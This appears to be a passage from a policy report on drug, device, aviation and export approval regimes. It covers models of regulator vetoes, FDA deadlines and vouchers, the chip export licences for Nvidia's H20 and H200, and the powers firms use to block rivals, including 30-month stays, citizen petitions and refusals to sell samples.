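As results arrive, everyone updates the estimated chance that the product is good. The company applies if this estimate rises to the evaluator's approval standard and gives up if it falls too low for further research to seem worth the money. The evaluator loses from approving a bad product and gains from approving a good one. The myopic cutoff is the estimate at which the expected loss and gain are equal. If the loss from a bad approval is nine times the gain from a good one, the cutoff is 90 percent.

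Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements, which they match loosely to the history of US drug regulation.

- The company may ask once, and the evaluator must say yes or no. The company stops its research as soon as the estimate reaches the cutoff, because more evidence could only hurt its chances. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to the years after 1905, when a council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but could not demand more research.
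- The evaluator may keep asking for more evidence, roughly as under the 1938 act. Since the company pays for the research, the evaluator sets a higher standard. The company then gives up sooner on doubtful products, because success has become more expensive.
- The evaluator commits to a standard in advance, roughly as after 1962. It does best by choosing one below the level it would otherwise insist on, so that the company keeps testing products it would have abandoned.

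Wrongful approvals are most common when the company can force a single decision and least common when the evaluator can always ask for more evidence. The order is reversed for wrongful refusals.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 drugs, each starts with a 60 percent chance of being good. The evaluator approves a drug when evidence raises that chance to 90 percent, and the company gives up if it falls to 20 percent. The probability of reaching the upper limit first is the starting distance from the lower limit divided by the distance between the two limits, or 40 ÷ 70. About 571 drugs win approval, 57 of them bad, and companies abandon 86 good ones. If a new official with a veto insists on 95 percent, and companies respond by giving up at 30 percent, bad approvals fall to 23 but companies abandon 162 good drugs. A count of formal refusals would include none of these abandoned drugs, because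 no official refused them.

Both the evaluator and the company do better when the evaluator commits to a standard in advance than when it leaves the standard open. It is less clear whether a committed evaluator is better than a company that can force a decision. If research were free and nobody minded waiting, a committed evaluator would make no errors. But when research is expensive enough or delay matters enough, Henry and Ottaviani find that society does better if the company can force the decision, because the evaluator ignores the cost of research and the company's gain from approval.

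The evaluator can still refuse, so this is not an argument for letting companies approve their own products. It also depends on valuing a dollar of company profit the same as a dollar of benefit to patients. Someone who cares only about patients would give the evaluator more power.

A regulator that also counts the cost of research may sometimes want less of it. When a drug's price is high, companies may run trials that are worth more to them than to the public, and a stricter standard can discourage those trials. The regulator may even block testing from the start, as the FDA does with clinical holds, although these also protect the volunteers. In 2013 the agency put on hold 8.9 percent of 1,410 applications to begin human trials, and it later authorized about half of the ones it had held.

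### Who decides to apply

Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and Michael Ting examine a firm's earlier choice of whether to apply at all. In their model, the firm starts out knowing things about its product that the regulator doesn't. It can submit the product, withdraw it, or run experiments that the regulator sees. Both sides want good products on the market, but the regulator has a higher standard.

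The regulator learns from the firm's behavior as well as from its data. If testing is expensive and a firm applies after very little of it, the regulator may suspect that the firm has a weak product and doesn't want to pay for more tests, so the regulator refuses more often. A firm that has paid for many expensive tests probably believes in its product, so the regulator is more willing to trust it. If testing is cheap for the firm, a long program is a worse sign, because a firm with a strong product would probably have applied earlier.

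This implies that after short testing, wrongful approvals should be more common among large firms, which can usually test more cheaply. After long testing, they should be more common among smaller firms. Wrongful refusals should follow the opposite pattern. Carpenter and Ting tested the prediction about wrongful approvals using about 25 years of FDA decisions on new drugs. They found consistent support, including for the surprising result that errors fall with firm size under some conditions. The data are observational, so other differences between large and small firms could explain part of the pattern.

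An extra veto that makes applying more expensive can deter firms with the worst products. But the regulator may then trust the remaining applicants too much, and Carpenter and Ting predict that wrongful approvals rise with the cost of applying. The regulator also cannot screen out products that fall just short of its standard.

Deterrence also changes the earlier calculation. If a strict rule deters enough bad applications to cut the share of unsafe products from one in 10 to one in 20, the ratio at which unanimity beats majority rule rises from about 23 to about 48, because fewer unsafe products remain for unanimity to block.

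### Reviews in sequence and in parallel

Three reviewers can work one after another or all at once. If all three must approve, the final decision is the same either way, but the cost and waiting time differ.

When reviews happen in sequence, a refusal ends the process and the later reviews don't take place. With the numbers used above, a safe product gets an average of 2.71 reviews and an unsafe one gets 1.24. The average across all products is 2.56, compared with three when everyone reviews at once. The reduction is small because most products are safe and safe products usually pass each review.

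If each review takes four months, an approved product waits a year when the reviews run in sequence but only four months when they run in parallel. Of the 1,000 products, 656 are safe and win approval, and sequential review keeps them off the market for about 437 more years in total than parallel review. Sequential review makes more sense when a cheap early check can eliminate many bad products before an expensive one begins. The FDA does this with a 60-day check for missing material before its specialists start working in parallel.

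With three reviewers, majority rule can shorten the wait because two approvals are enough, even if the third reviewer is slow. Under unanimity, approval has to wait for the slowest reviewer, who can block a product by not deciding.

### What deadlines do to quality

A deadline limits that power, but it can also make reviewers less careful. If haste raises each reviewer's chance of passing an unsafe product from 20 to 30 percent, the share of unsafe products that pass under majority rule rises from 10.4 to 21.6 percent.

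The FDA's user-fee deadlines offer some evidence on whether this happens. The 10-month goal for standard reviews dates from 1997, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The agency promised to decide 90 percent of applications on time, although no law required it to. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

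In a March 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied drug safety using approval times for new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Many approvals came just before the deadline, Carpenter told the Harvard News Office (2008). Drugs approved in the last two months before it were four to five times as likely to later need a serious safety warning or leave the market, Relias Media's *News Briefs* reported. The comparison group included drugs approved earlier and those approved after the deadline. Vioxx was among the drugs approved near the deadline.

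Haste is a plausible explanation for the later problems with drugs approved near the deadline. Difficult drugs may take longer to review, which would put more of them near the deadline even if nobody rushed, but drugs that missed the deadline were presumably difficult too, and they had fewer problems later. The extra months may also have given companies time to supply better data, which could explain some of the difference. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed the study and was preparing a rebuttal. Withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs can change the ratio considerably.

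The researchers recommended "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as quoted in Psychiatric Times, but they did not want a return to slow reviews. More staff would let the agency finish sooner without giving each application less attention, while a deadline alone changes only when reviewers must stop.

### What the models leave out

Sah and Stiglitz assume that reviewers report only yes or no. Real reviewers can explain their reasons, and one who finds a serious defect may persuade the others without a veto. They can also agree on conditions, as the export departments do, so a veto can change the terms of an approval rather than block it.

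Sah and Stiglitz's basic model also assumes that each reviewer's accuracy is fixed, although people may check less carefully when they know that others will check too. If approval must be unanimous, three independent reviewers let through fewer unsafe products than one careful reviewer until each of the three would pass about 58 percent of unsafe products. Under majority rule, that threshold is 29 percent. Sah and Stiglitz show that, under certain conditions, a reviewer who shares the committee's goals does better to follow the evidence than to vote against it. They do not analyze a reviewer who approves everything and leaves the work to colleagues.

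Henry and Ottaviani treat approval as irreversible and assume that companies report their results truthfully. When a regulator can quickly recall a product, a wrongful approval does less harm, so the case for extra vetoes is weaker. When companies report falsely, an independent test becomes more valuable, but another review of the same false report does not.

The hardest numbers to find are a and b, because wrongful refusals leave little evidence. Carpenter and Ting made predictions about both errors, but they could use the FDA's records to test only the predictions about wrongful approvals.

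## Approval rules that favor some firms over others

An approval system can make few errors overall and still favor some companies over others whose products are just as safe. Governments occasionally create this advantage on purpose, for example to help small firms. More often it comes from an ordinary feature of the rules, such as a flat fee or a lighter test for products that resemble older ones.

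### Two meanings of fairness

A rule can be fair in two senses: it applies the same standard to products with equal risks, or small and new companies can bear its burdens. A migraine pill that damages livers does the same harm whether a startup or a multinational makes it, so in the first sense both companies should have to produce the same evidence. But the same requirement can burden a startup far more. In fiscal 2026 the FDA charged about $4.7 million to review a new drug application with clinical data, which is less than 0.01 percent of a large company's $50 billion in annual sales but nearly 16 percent of the $30 million a startup might have raised.

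The two senses conflict when the burden is a safety test. If the startup may skip a large trial because it can't afford one, its patients take a risk that the multinational's patients don't. Fees create no such conflict, because paying one provides no evidence about the pill. A government can waive a small company's fee, answer its questions early and publish clear instructions without lowering the standard. Exempting the company from tests makes sense only if small companies' products are also less dangerous, which some size thresholds lawmakers have proposed for AI assume.

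### First entrants and later ones

The first company to offer a drug for a disease tends to get a faster answer from the FDA than the companies that follow. Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, modeled a regulator that is uncertain about each new product, then tested the model on the time the FDA took over new drug applications. Approval took roughly 3.6 months longer for each standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry. (On a logarithmic scale, going from first to second counts as much as going from second to fourth.)

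One possible explanation is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the established companies it oversees. But the same pattern can appear when an agency cares only about patients. Suppose 100,000 people have an untreated disease, and the first drug helps 60,000 of them. A second drug that helps three-quarters of the remaining patients adds only 30,000. Each month of delay for the first drug leaves twice as many people without help as a month of delay for the second, and patient organizations will probably complain more loudly. The agency has reason to approve the first drug sooner and spend longer checking the second, even if the second works better.

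Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues call this "consumer co-optation", and the FDA data fit it better than capture. But the two explanations predict similar approval times, so the data can't establish the agency's motives. Part of the gap in approval times also comes from the FDA's stated policy of giving priority review to drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments, which the first drug for a disease usually does. Whatever the reason, a company that arrives fourth with a slightly better drug waits longer for approval.

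A company's status may also affect how long review takes. Overcoming Bias' *FDA Serves Status* quotes research on 884 new drug applications from 1990 to 2004. Companies in the top 15 percent on a measure of scientific status spent about 200 fewer days in review than a company of median status, and the drug's quality did not seem to be the main reason. Some of that advantage could be legitimate if experienced companies submit more complete applications.

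Medical devices show the opposite pattern. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first high-risk device in a category spent 34 percent longer in review than later ones. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months for first devices and 21 for later ones. The working paper behind the article covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories, with first entrants from 1977 to 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

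The FDA's lack of a settled way to evaluate the first device in a category contributed more to this delay than the technology's novelty, which explained little of it. Approval times fell once the agency published objective guidelines. This may also explain why drugs differ. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reported that Stern described drugs as "a relatively homogeneous category of products" with a long history of regulation. The FDA knows what a migraine trial should look like before anyone applies, but the first maker of a new kind of device may have to work out the tests with the agency. Its rivals then benefit without doing that work.

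Stern estimated that the delay cost the first company $6.7 million, compared with an average of $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market. Fierce Biotech's *Study* reports that private companies with revenue below $500 million made 14 percent of the later devices but only 7 percent of the first ones. Small companies may avoid going first because they can't afford the wait. They may also lack the money to develop novel devices for reasons unrelated to the FDA. The data cover only approved devices, so they leave out any company that ran out of money during the review.

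### Fees, waivers and faster review

The FDA can waive the application fee for a company that has fewer than 500 employees, including those of its affiliates, has no approved drug on the market and is submitting its first application. Companies usually owe no application fee for a drug that treats a rare disease. These exceptions lower costs for small firms but do not change the evidence they must supply. The effect is probably modest, because large trials usually cost far more than the fee and a small company with one drug on the market pays the full fee for its second.

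The FDA can also give some companies a faster review through vouchers, of which there are now two very different kinds.

| | Tradable priority review vouchers, since 2007 | National priority vouchers, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How a company gets one | It wins approval of a drug for a kind of disease or threat that Congress has named | FDA officials select a product that fits one of five national priorities |
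| Target review time | 6 months after the 60-day check | 1 to 2 months |
| Can the company sell it? | Yes | No |

Congress created tradable vouchers to encourage work on neglected tropical diseases and later added rare childhood diseases and threats such as smallpox. A company that earns a voucher can use it to speed up the review of a different drug, which would otherwise get a 10-month review, or sell it to another company. Known prices have ranged from $67.5 million to $350 million, so a small company can sell a voucher to pay for its next trial. The buyer is usually a large company, and its drug doesn't have to meet any special medical need. Unless the FDA adds staff, these faster reviews may make companies without vouchers wait longer.

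There is little evidence that tradable vouchers lead to new treatments. GAO reported in 2020 that the few existing studies had found little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies it interviewed said vouchers had influenced their decisions, but companies that profit from vouchers have reason to say so. Some vouchers also reward very little new work. In 2014 Knight Therapeutics earned a voucher for miltefosine, a drug for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis that other countries had used for years, and sold the voucher to Gilead for $125 million.

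National priority vouchers give officials much more discretion. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five priorities: public health crises, innovative therapies, large unmet medical needs, domestic manufacturing and affordability. The last two concern where a company makes a drug and what it charges, so two drugs with equal risks and benefits can get very different review times. The FDA's older breakthrough program is narrower. It gives extra guidance to companies whose early evidence suggests a substantial improvement over existing treatments, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank.

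The faster review can be worth a lot of money to a firm. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the program sped up several approvals by eight months or more. A drug with annual sales of $600 million brings in about $400 million in eight months.

Critics suspected that the administration was rewarding companies that met President Trump's demands, such as lower drug prices. On November 6, 2025, Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk announced price agreements with Trump, and the FDA awarded vouchers for weight-loss drugs from both companies the same day. Affordability was an official ground for a voucher, so the timing does not prove favoritism. The suspicion is hard to test because a price cut can be both a political favor and a valid qualification.

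Even companies that wanted faster reviews complained about the selection process. Kinnari Patel, who heads a think tank, said in BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* that the criteria were not as "transparent and standardized as we would like". BioSpace's *FDA's new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many 'uncomfortable'* reports that representatives of Johnson & Johnson, Merck, smaller biotech companies and patient groups asked the FDA at a public hearing in June 2026 to explain how it chose products. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, told BioSpace that the program duplicated existing ones and should end. A voucher could also draw unwelcome attention from senior officials. Sanofi reportedly asked the FDA to take back its voucher for Tzield after the drug center's acting head intervened, and her successor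 confirmed the intervention in a memo.

The FDA replies in its *FAQs* that it has published the selection criteria and the names or roles of the people involved. It adds that the review council only makes nonbinding recommendations to the director of the relevant center, and that approval standards are the same as for other drugs. Earlier press reports that senior officials voted on approvals seem to conflict with the claim that the council only makes recommendations. Even if the standards are the same, the selected drugs have different deadlines. The published criteria don't help much, because many drugs address a "large unmet medical need" and a company has no way to tell why the FDA chose a rival's drug.

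By mid-November 2026, the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, but it had awarded none since Commissioner Makary left in May. Officials said the pilot was continuing, but McGovern, citing Reuters, reports that new applications did not advance. Career scientists were again managing the review schedules for the nine drugs left in the program. Companies that had planned around a review of one or two months could no longer rely on getting one.

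### Older standards for modified products

Regulators often ask less of a modified product than of a new one. In aviation, the "changed product rule", section 21.101 of the federal aviation regulations, requires a modified aircraft to meet current requirements, but with broad exceptions. A manufacturer can generally use older requirements if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the current requirement would add little safety or be impractical.

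These rules mainly benefit companies that already have an approved design. Boeing could certify parts of the 737 MAX to older standards, while Bombardier had to meet current requirements throughout its C Series, a new airliner of roughly similar size. A new manufacturer has no old airliner to modify. Other companies can get approval for changes to an existing aircraft, such as a new cabin system, but this doesn't help them launch a competing airliner.

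The exceptions can still improve safety. If every change required a manufacturer to bring the whole aircraft up to current standards, it might keep building the old model without a better engine or braking system. Years of safe flight are also evidence about the parts that stay the same. The case for older standards weakens as modifications accumulate, because a new part can affect an old one in ways that past flights did not test. Under the first sense of fairness, an exception is reasonable only where the old part is about as safe as one that meets current rules. The cost of redesigning the part is a separate reason for an exception, and it favors the company with the old design.

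The FDA usually requires full premarket approval for high-risk medical devices, with evidence that the device is safe and effective. For most moderate-risk devices, the maker instead files a "510(k)" notice showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety questions and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Most 510(k) notices include no clinical trial data.

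Device clearance is more open to newcomers than aviation's changed product rule because a company can use a rival's device as the predicate. But it still favors followers over pioneers, since a company with nothing to compare its device to must take a slower route. The weakness is that each device in a long chain can differ slightly from the one before, until the newest has little in common with the first. DePuy's ASR XL metal hip reached the US market through such a chain in 2005, without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed a second operation.

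Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found evidence that lighter rules can help small companies. He compared established device types for which the FDA eased its requirements with others for which it did not. Companies introduced more and better new technologies in the deregulated types, and the increase was largest among smaller firms and those with little regulatory experience. More firms also entered, and prices fell for the medical procedures that used the devices.

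A summary for the Cato Institute says the research also provides evidence that deregulation can improve safety. If the results applied to all of the roughly 2,500 moderate-risk device types, the benefits lost under current rules could reach $55 billion a year. That is a large extrapolation. The FDA presumably chose to deregulate devices it already understood well, so the same change could be much riskier for others. The study supports easing requirements that experience has shown add little, which is different from letting small companies skip tests that larger ones must pass.

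### The licenses for Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips

The rules described so far apply, at least on paper, to any company that qualifies. In the summer of 2025, the US government instead negotiated terms with particular companies. It had begun requiring a license for Nvidia's H20 chip in April, and in August President Trump agreed to allow sales to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. AMD accepted a similar arrangement. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said later that month that officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had published no regulation requiring it.

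Nvidia warned investors that such a demand could "benefit competitors that are not subject to such arrangements" (quoted in Capital Brief, 2025). Another chipmaker could not look up the price of a license or know whether it would get the same offer. The legal basis was also doubtful. Former officials told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging for processing or considering a license application. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Constitution also prohibits federal taxes on exports.

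The government used a more formal process for the H200, a more powerful chip. Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25 percent, and he promised the same terms to AMD, Intel and others. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule that replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie, the rule covers chips below stated limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, so any company can check whether its product qualifies.

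The government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, chips made in Taiwan must pass through the United States for a security review before they go to China. The tariff applies when they enter the United States. The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggests in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* that this may be a way around the ban on license fees. A company that made similar chips in an American factory would presumably owe no import tariff.

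A published rule can also favor large companies. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for these exports, which include independent testing in the United States, screening of customers, and a cap on sales to China and Macau at half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use. A company that sells a million chips in the United States could export 500,000. A startup that sells 10,000 identical chips there could export only 5,000. The cap protects supply for American buyers, but the startup's chips are no more dangerous in China.

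Officials also kept wide discretion over individual licenses. From December 2025 through May 2026, the government approved shipments of 879,000 chips out of 3.4 million requested, according to data that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 and that The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reported. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reported that Tencent, Baidu and BYD got all the chips they requested, but Alibaba got 75,000 of about 950,000, or 8 percent.

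The Pentagon's list of companies linked to China's military does not explain that difference. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, while Alibaba appeared on it briefly in February 2026 and returned only in June. The size of Alibaba's request or secret intelligence might explain it, but Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that the bureau did not respond to a request for comment. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said Under Secretary Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Other exporters were waiting months for licenses that year.

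The sales have since stopped. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H20 and the H200, to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" them to China, The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reported. She did not say why. The US licenses did not guarantee delivery, because China also restricted imports. About 600,000 H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

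### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Published approval criteria have the best evidence behind them. In Stern's data, objective guidelines shortened device reviews, which should matter most to companies that cannot afford a long negotiation with the regulator. The criteria have to be specific enough for a company to predict the result, and the five goals for national priority vouchers are too vague for that. The White House has not published its framework for reviewing frontier AI models, so developers' rivals and the public can't check its decisions against even vague criteria.

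An agency's written reasons let a company compare its treatment with a rival's. The evidence that they help comes mostly from individual cases, such as the Plan B dispute. Nobody appears to have measured whether an agency treats companies more equally when it must explain each decision.

With equal clocks, products in the same category get the same deadline. The FDA's standard and priority reviews come close to this, since the faster deadline depends on a drug's medical value. Equal deadlines remove one way to reward a favored company, but they do not guarantee careful reviews. Carpenter found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, which is a reason to be cautious about a target of one or two months. The 12 approvals under the national priority program are too few and too recent to show whether the program has had the same effect.

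Conflict-of-interest rules stop officials from deciding cases in which they have a financial stake. Zhang and colleagues' study of advisory committees does not show whether such conflicts changed the members' own votes. The usual rules do not cover political interests. An official who owns no drug stock may still want to reward a company for a price cut that the president can announce.

Companies need trade secret protection because they must show reviewers designs and data that a rival could copy. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose such information without authorization. The main argument for this protection is that a company that expects leaks has reason to submit as little as possible. But secrecy also hides unequal treatment. The public learned how differently the government had treated Alibaba and Tencent only because the House committee's chairman used the Export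 Control Reform Act to release the licensing data. An agency can often limit the conflict between secrecy and public scrutiny by publishing the reasons for its decisions without the technical details.

An appeal can correct an unfair decision, as the Plan B case also showed, but it helps rich companies more, because a startup may run out of money during a two-year wait for a court ruling that a multinational can survive. A company also cannot use the drug statute's appeal provision to challenge the faster review that the FDA gave its rival.

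## Powers firms already have to block products

Once a company's migraine pill is on sale, American law gives the company several ways to delay a cheaper copy, and many states let hospitals contest new competitors. A company that uses such a power gains from the delay whether or not the rival's product is any good. Stopping its own product usually loses the company money, so that decision is easier to trust. When a company controls whether its own product is sold, the main worry is that managers will sell something they should have held back.

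### The Qualified Person in European drug factories

European drug law deals with that worry by letting one individual stop a sale against the company's wishes. The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires every drug manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, who normally needs a science degree and two years' experience at a licensed manufacturer. For each batch (the medicine made in one production run), the Qualified Person certifies in a register that the company made and tested it according to the law and the terms of the drug's approval. The company may not sell the batch without that certification. American rules give a similar task to a company's quality control unit rather than to a named individual.

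Suppose a factory in Ireland makes a batch of 500,000 migraine tablets, and a test shows that some contain too little active ingredient. The sales director may want to ship them anyway because pharmacies are running out. If the Qualified Person refuses to certify the batch, neither the sales director nor the chief executive can sign instead.

One person can't watch every step of production, so the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), a guideline on releasing batches, lets the Qualified Person rely on colleagues and the company's quality system for many of the checks. The Qualified Person must still certify personally. *The new Annex 16 is coming into Force* counts 21 responsibilities for which this reliance is allowed and quotes the guideline's condition that the Qualified Person have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

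Qualified Persons are personally responsible for what they sign. The European Union requires member states to enforce Qualified Persons' duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. A state may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin.

The Qualified Person's best protection from their employer is that the company needs the certificate, so it can't ignore a refusal. The directive also requires the company to enable the Qualified Person to do the job, and to tell the regulator immediately if it replaces that person unexpectedly. A separate 2019 EU directive forbids retaliation against workers who report breaches of certain EU laws, including medicines law.

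These protections have gaps. The company pays the Qualified Person, and if it employs several, it can take a doubtful batch to the most accommodating one. Notifying the regulator of a sudden replacement doesn't reinstate the person who was replaced. The 2019 directive protects people who report a breach, but it is less clear that it covers someone who only refuses to sign. NSF-DBA, a training firm, described strong demand for guidance on whether Qualified Persons should be independent of the head of production, but the regulators' plan for revising Annex 16 excluded that question. A Qualified Person can also certify a bad batch in good faith if colleagues hide a failed test, much as FAA staff relied on what Boeing told them.

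The power is also narrow. The Qualified Person checks each batch against the approved specification, so a batch that meets it passes even if the approved drug damages the liver.

### The automatic 30-month stay

A 1984 US law lets a company that copies a drug rely on the original's clinical trials. The company mainly has to show that its version contains the same active ingredient and delivers it to the body in the same way. According to the FDA, the law aimed to balance protecting innovation against increasing competition. It gave generic companies a much cheaper route to approval, and it gave brand-name companies longer patents and an automatic delay in a generic's approval when they sue.

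A brand-name drug company lists its patents with the FDA, which does not judge whether they are valid. A generic company that wants to sell before a listed patent expires must declare that the patent is invalid or that its copy doesn't infringe it, and notify the brand-name company. If the brand-name company sues within 45 days, the FDA cannot give final approval for 30 months, unless the generic company wins or the two sides settle sooner. The brand-name company gets this delay just by suing on time, while in most other industries a patent holder who wants to keep a rival off the market during a lawsuit must persuade a judge that it will probably win.

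Brand-name companies once extended this power by listing new patents after a generic company had applied and getting a new stay for each. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law, reported in 2002 that companies had done this with eight drugs, adding four to 40 months to the first stay. In 2003 Congress generally limited brand-name companies to one stay per generic application.

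The remaining stay seems to matter less than its length suggests. *The timing of 30-month stay expirations and generic entry*, a study of drugs whose first generic appeared from 2013 to 2020, found that the stay ended a median of 3.2 years before the generic went on sale, and concluded that stays were unlikely to delay generics. That is only a median, though, and a stay could still matter a great deal for a drug with weak patents and a rival that is ready to sell.

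Patents and the cost of losing a lawsuit probably explain more of the wait. A generic company with FDA approval can launch "at risk" before the litigation ends, but if it loses, it may owe damages larger than its own profits. Drake, He and colleagues (2021) found that the companies usually settled first. In their model, a generic company that has already won in district court will generally profit from launching before the appeal ends.

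A settlement can also delay companies that took no part in it. The first generic company to challenge a patent usually gets 180 days on the market before the FDA may approve later challengers. If it agrees with the brand-name company to delay its launch, the later challengers may have to wait too. The FDA has suggested that Congress may need to reexamine these rules.

Defenders of the stay argue that a patent is a legal right, and that damages paid years later may not make up for a price that has already collapsed. This is a good reason to give a court time to decide whether the patent is valid, but a weaker reason for an automatic delay, which protects bad patents as well as good ones. If stays usually run out years before a generic is ready, brand-name companies would also lose little by having to ask a judge for the delay, as other patent holders do.

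### Citizen petitions against generic drugs

Anyone can file a citizen petition with the FDA, as the plaintiffs in the Plan B case did to seek wider access. A brand-name company can use one to ask the agency to require more tests from a generic applicant. The defense of such petitions is that the company may know something the FDA doesn't. For example, an inhaler's maker may have learned from years of production that a small change in particle size alters the dose that reaches the lungs.

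Critics suspected that companies were filing petitions mainly to keep the FDA busy while they went on selling at full price. Congress responded in 2007 by adding section 505(q) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA may now delay a generic because of a petition only if it finds the delay necessary to protect public health, and it must answer the petition within 150 days.

The FDA's *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications* gives the outcomes of petitions resolved from fiscal 2008 through fiscal 2023.

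| Outcome | Petitions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Denied | 189 | 71% |
| Partly granted | 58 | 22% |
| Granted | 10 | 4% |
| Withdrawn | 8 | 3% |

Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, found a higher denial rate. According to Becker's Hospital Review, he found that brand-name companies filed 92 percent of petitions between 2011 and 2015 and that the FDA denied more than nine in 10. The FDA's own table shows a denial rate of 69 percent for those fiscal years, or 93 percent if partly granted petitions count as denials, which may explain the difference.

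The strongest defense of these petitions is that the FDA granted at least part of the request in about a quarter of all cases. Some of those requests may have been trivial, or things the agency would have done anyway, but the figure is too high to dismiss every petition as a stalling tactic.

Formal delays have been rare under the 2007 law. Policy & Medicine's *FDA Raises Issue of Citizen Petitions* (2016) reproduces an FDA table in which nine petitions delayed 10 approvals over eight years. The FDA attributed one more delay, of 28 days, to a petition in fiscal 2016. It received 11 petitions in fiscal 2019 and four in fiscal 2023, and reported no delayed approvals in either year. The agency itself decides what counts as a delay, so these counts could exclude reviews that slowed partly because of a petition.

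Petitions also take up time the FDA could spend on other work. The agency says it has met the 150-day deadline partly by moving staff away from other tasks, including petitions that raise safety concerns. Since 2019 it has said it will refer a petition to the FTC if it finds that the main purpose was delay. It made no such finding in fiscal 2023.

### Refusing to sell samples

A generic company has to compare its copy with the original drug, so it needs a few thousand doses of the original. It can usually buy them from a wholesaler. But if the brand-name company sells only through selected pharmacies, it can refuse to supply a potential rival, which then can't complete its application. This power came from the ordinary freedom to choose one's customers, not from any statute.

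Some refusals to sell samples involved dangerous drugs. Celgene sells thalidomide, under the name Thalomid, to treat a complication of leprosy and a blood cancer. The drug causes severe birth defects, so the FDA requires strict controls on who receives it. The generic company Mylan sued Celgene in 2014, alleging that Celgene had used those controls as a pretext for refusing to sell it samples. The companies settled in 2019.

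Daraprim, a treatment for a parasitic infection, had no such safety program and no remaining patent. Martin Shkreli's company, which owned the drug, raised the price in 2015 from less than $20 a pill to $750 and made its distributors agree not to sell to generic drug makers. In January 2022 a federal judge ruled that Shkreli had illegally delayed competition, partly by blocking access to samples, and banned him from the drug industry for life. The case suggests that firms can easily use this informal power even when neither patents nor safety justifies it.

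The CREATES Act, which Congress passed in December 2019, lets a generic company sue a brand-name company if it cannot get enough samples of a drug on commercially reasonable terms within 31 days of asking. A court can order the sale and award legal fees. If the brand-name company had no legitimate business reason to refuse, the court can also award a payment of up to that company's revenue from the drug during the delay. For drugs with special safety controls, the generic company must first get FDA authorization showing that it will handle the samples safely. The act also protects the brand-name company from liability if the generic company mishandles them.

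This addresses the safety argument without leaving the decision to the company that profits from refusing. The act's effect on competition is hard to measure because when the threat of a lawsuit persuades a company to sell, there is no lawsuit to count. The act also doesn't help a generic company that gets its samples but then faces years of patent litigation.

### Kentucky's moving companies

Certificate-of-need laws require a newcomer to prove that the market needs another supplier. Raleigh Bruner's Kentucky moving company, Wildcat Moving, grew to five trucks and 31 workers without the certificate that state law required. To get one, an applicant had to show that it was "fit, willing, and able" and that existing services were inadequate. Existing movers could file a protest, which required the state to hold a hearing.

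According to the record in *Bruner v. Zawacki* (2014), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky, 39 companies applied to enter Kentucky's moving business from 2007 until Bruner sued in 2012, and existing movers filed 114 protests. They protested 19 of the applications that had reached an outcome. Sixteen of those applicants gave up, and the state refused the other three after a hearing. One protester testified that the applicant "would be a great mover" but that Louisville didn't need another one.

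The state offered several defenses of its system, and the judge compared each with the record.

- Protecting customers' belongings is a legitimate goal, but no protester had ever offered information about an applicant's safety record. The "fit, willing, and able" test already covered competence.
- The state's expert warned that too many movers could enter the market and cut corners to survive. State officials testified that they had never heard of "excess entry" and did not consider it.
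- The state said that public notice of each application informed customers. No member of the public had ever protested or taken part in a hearing.

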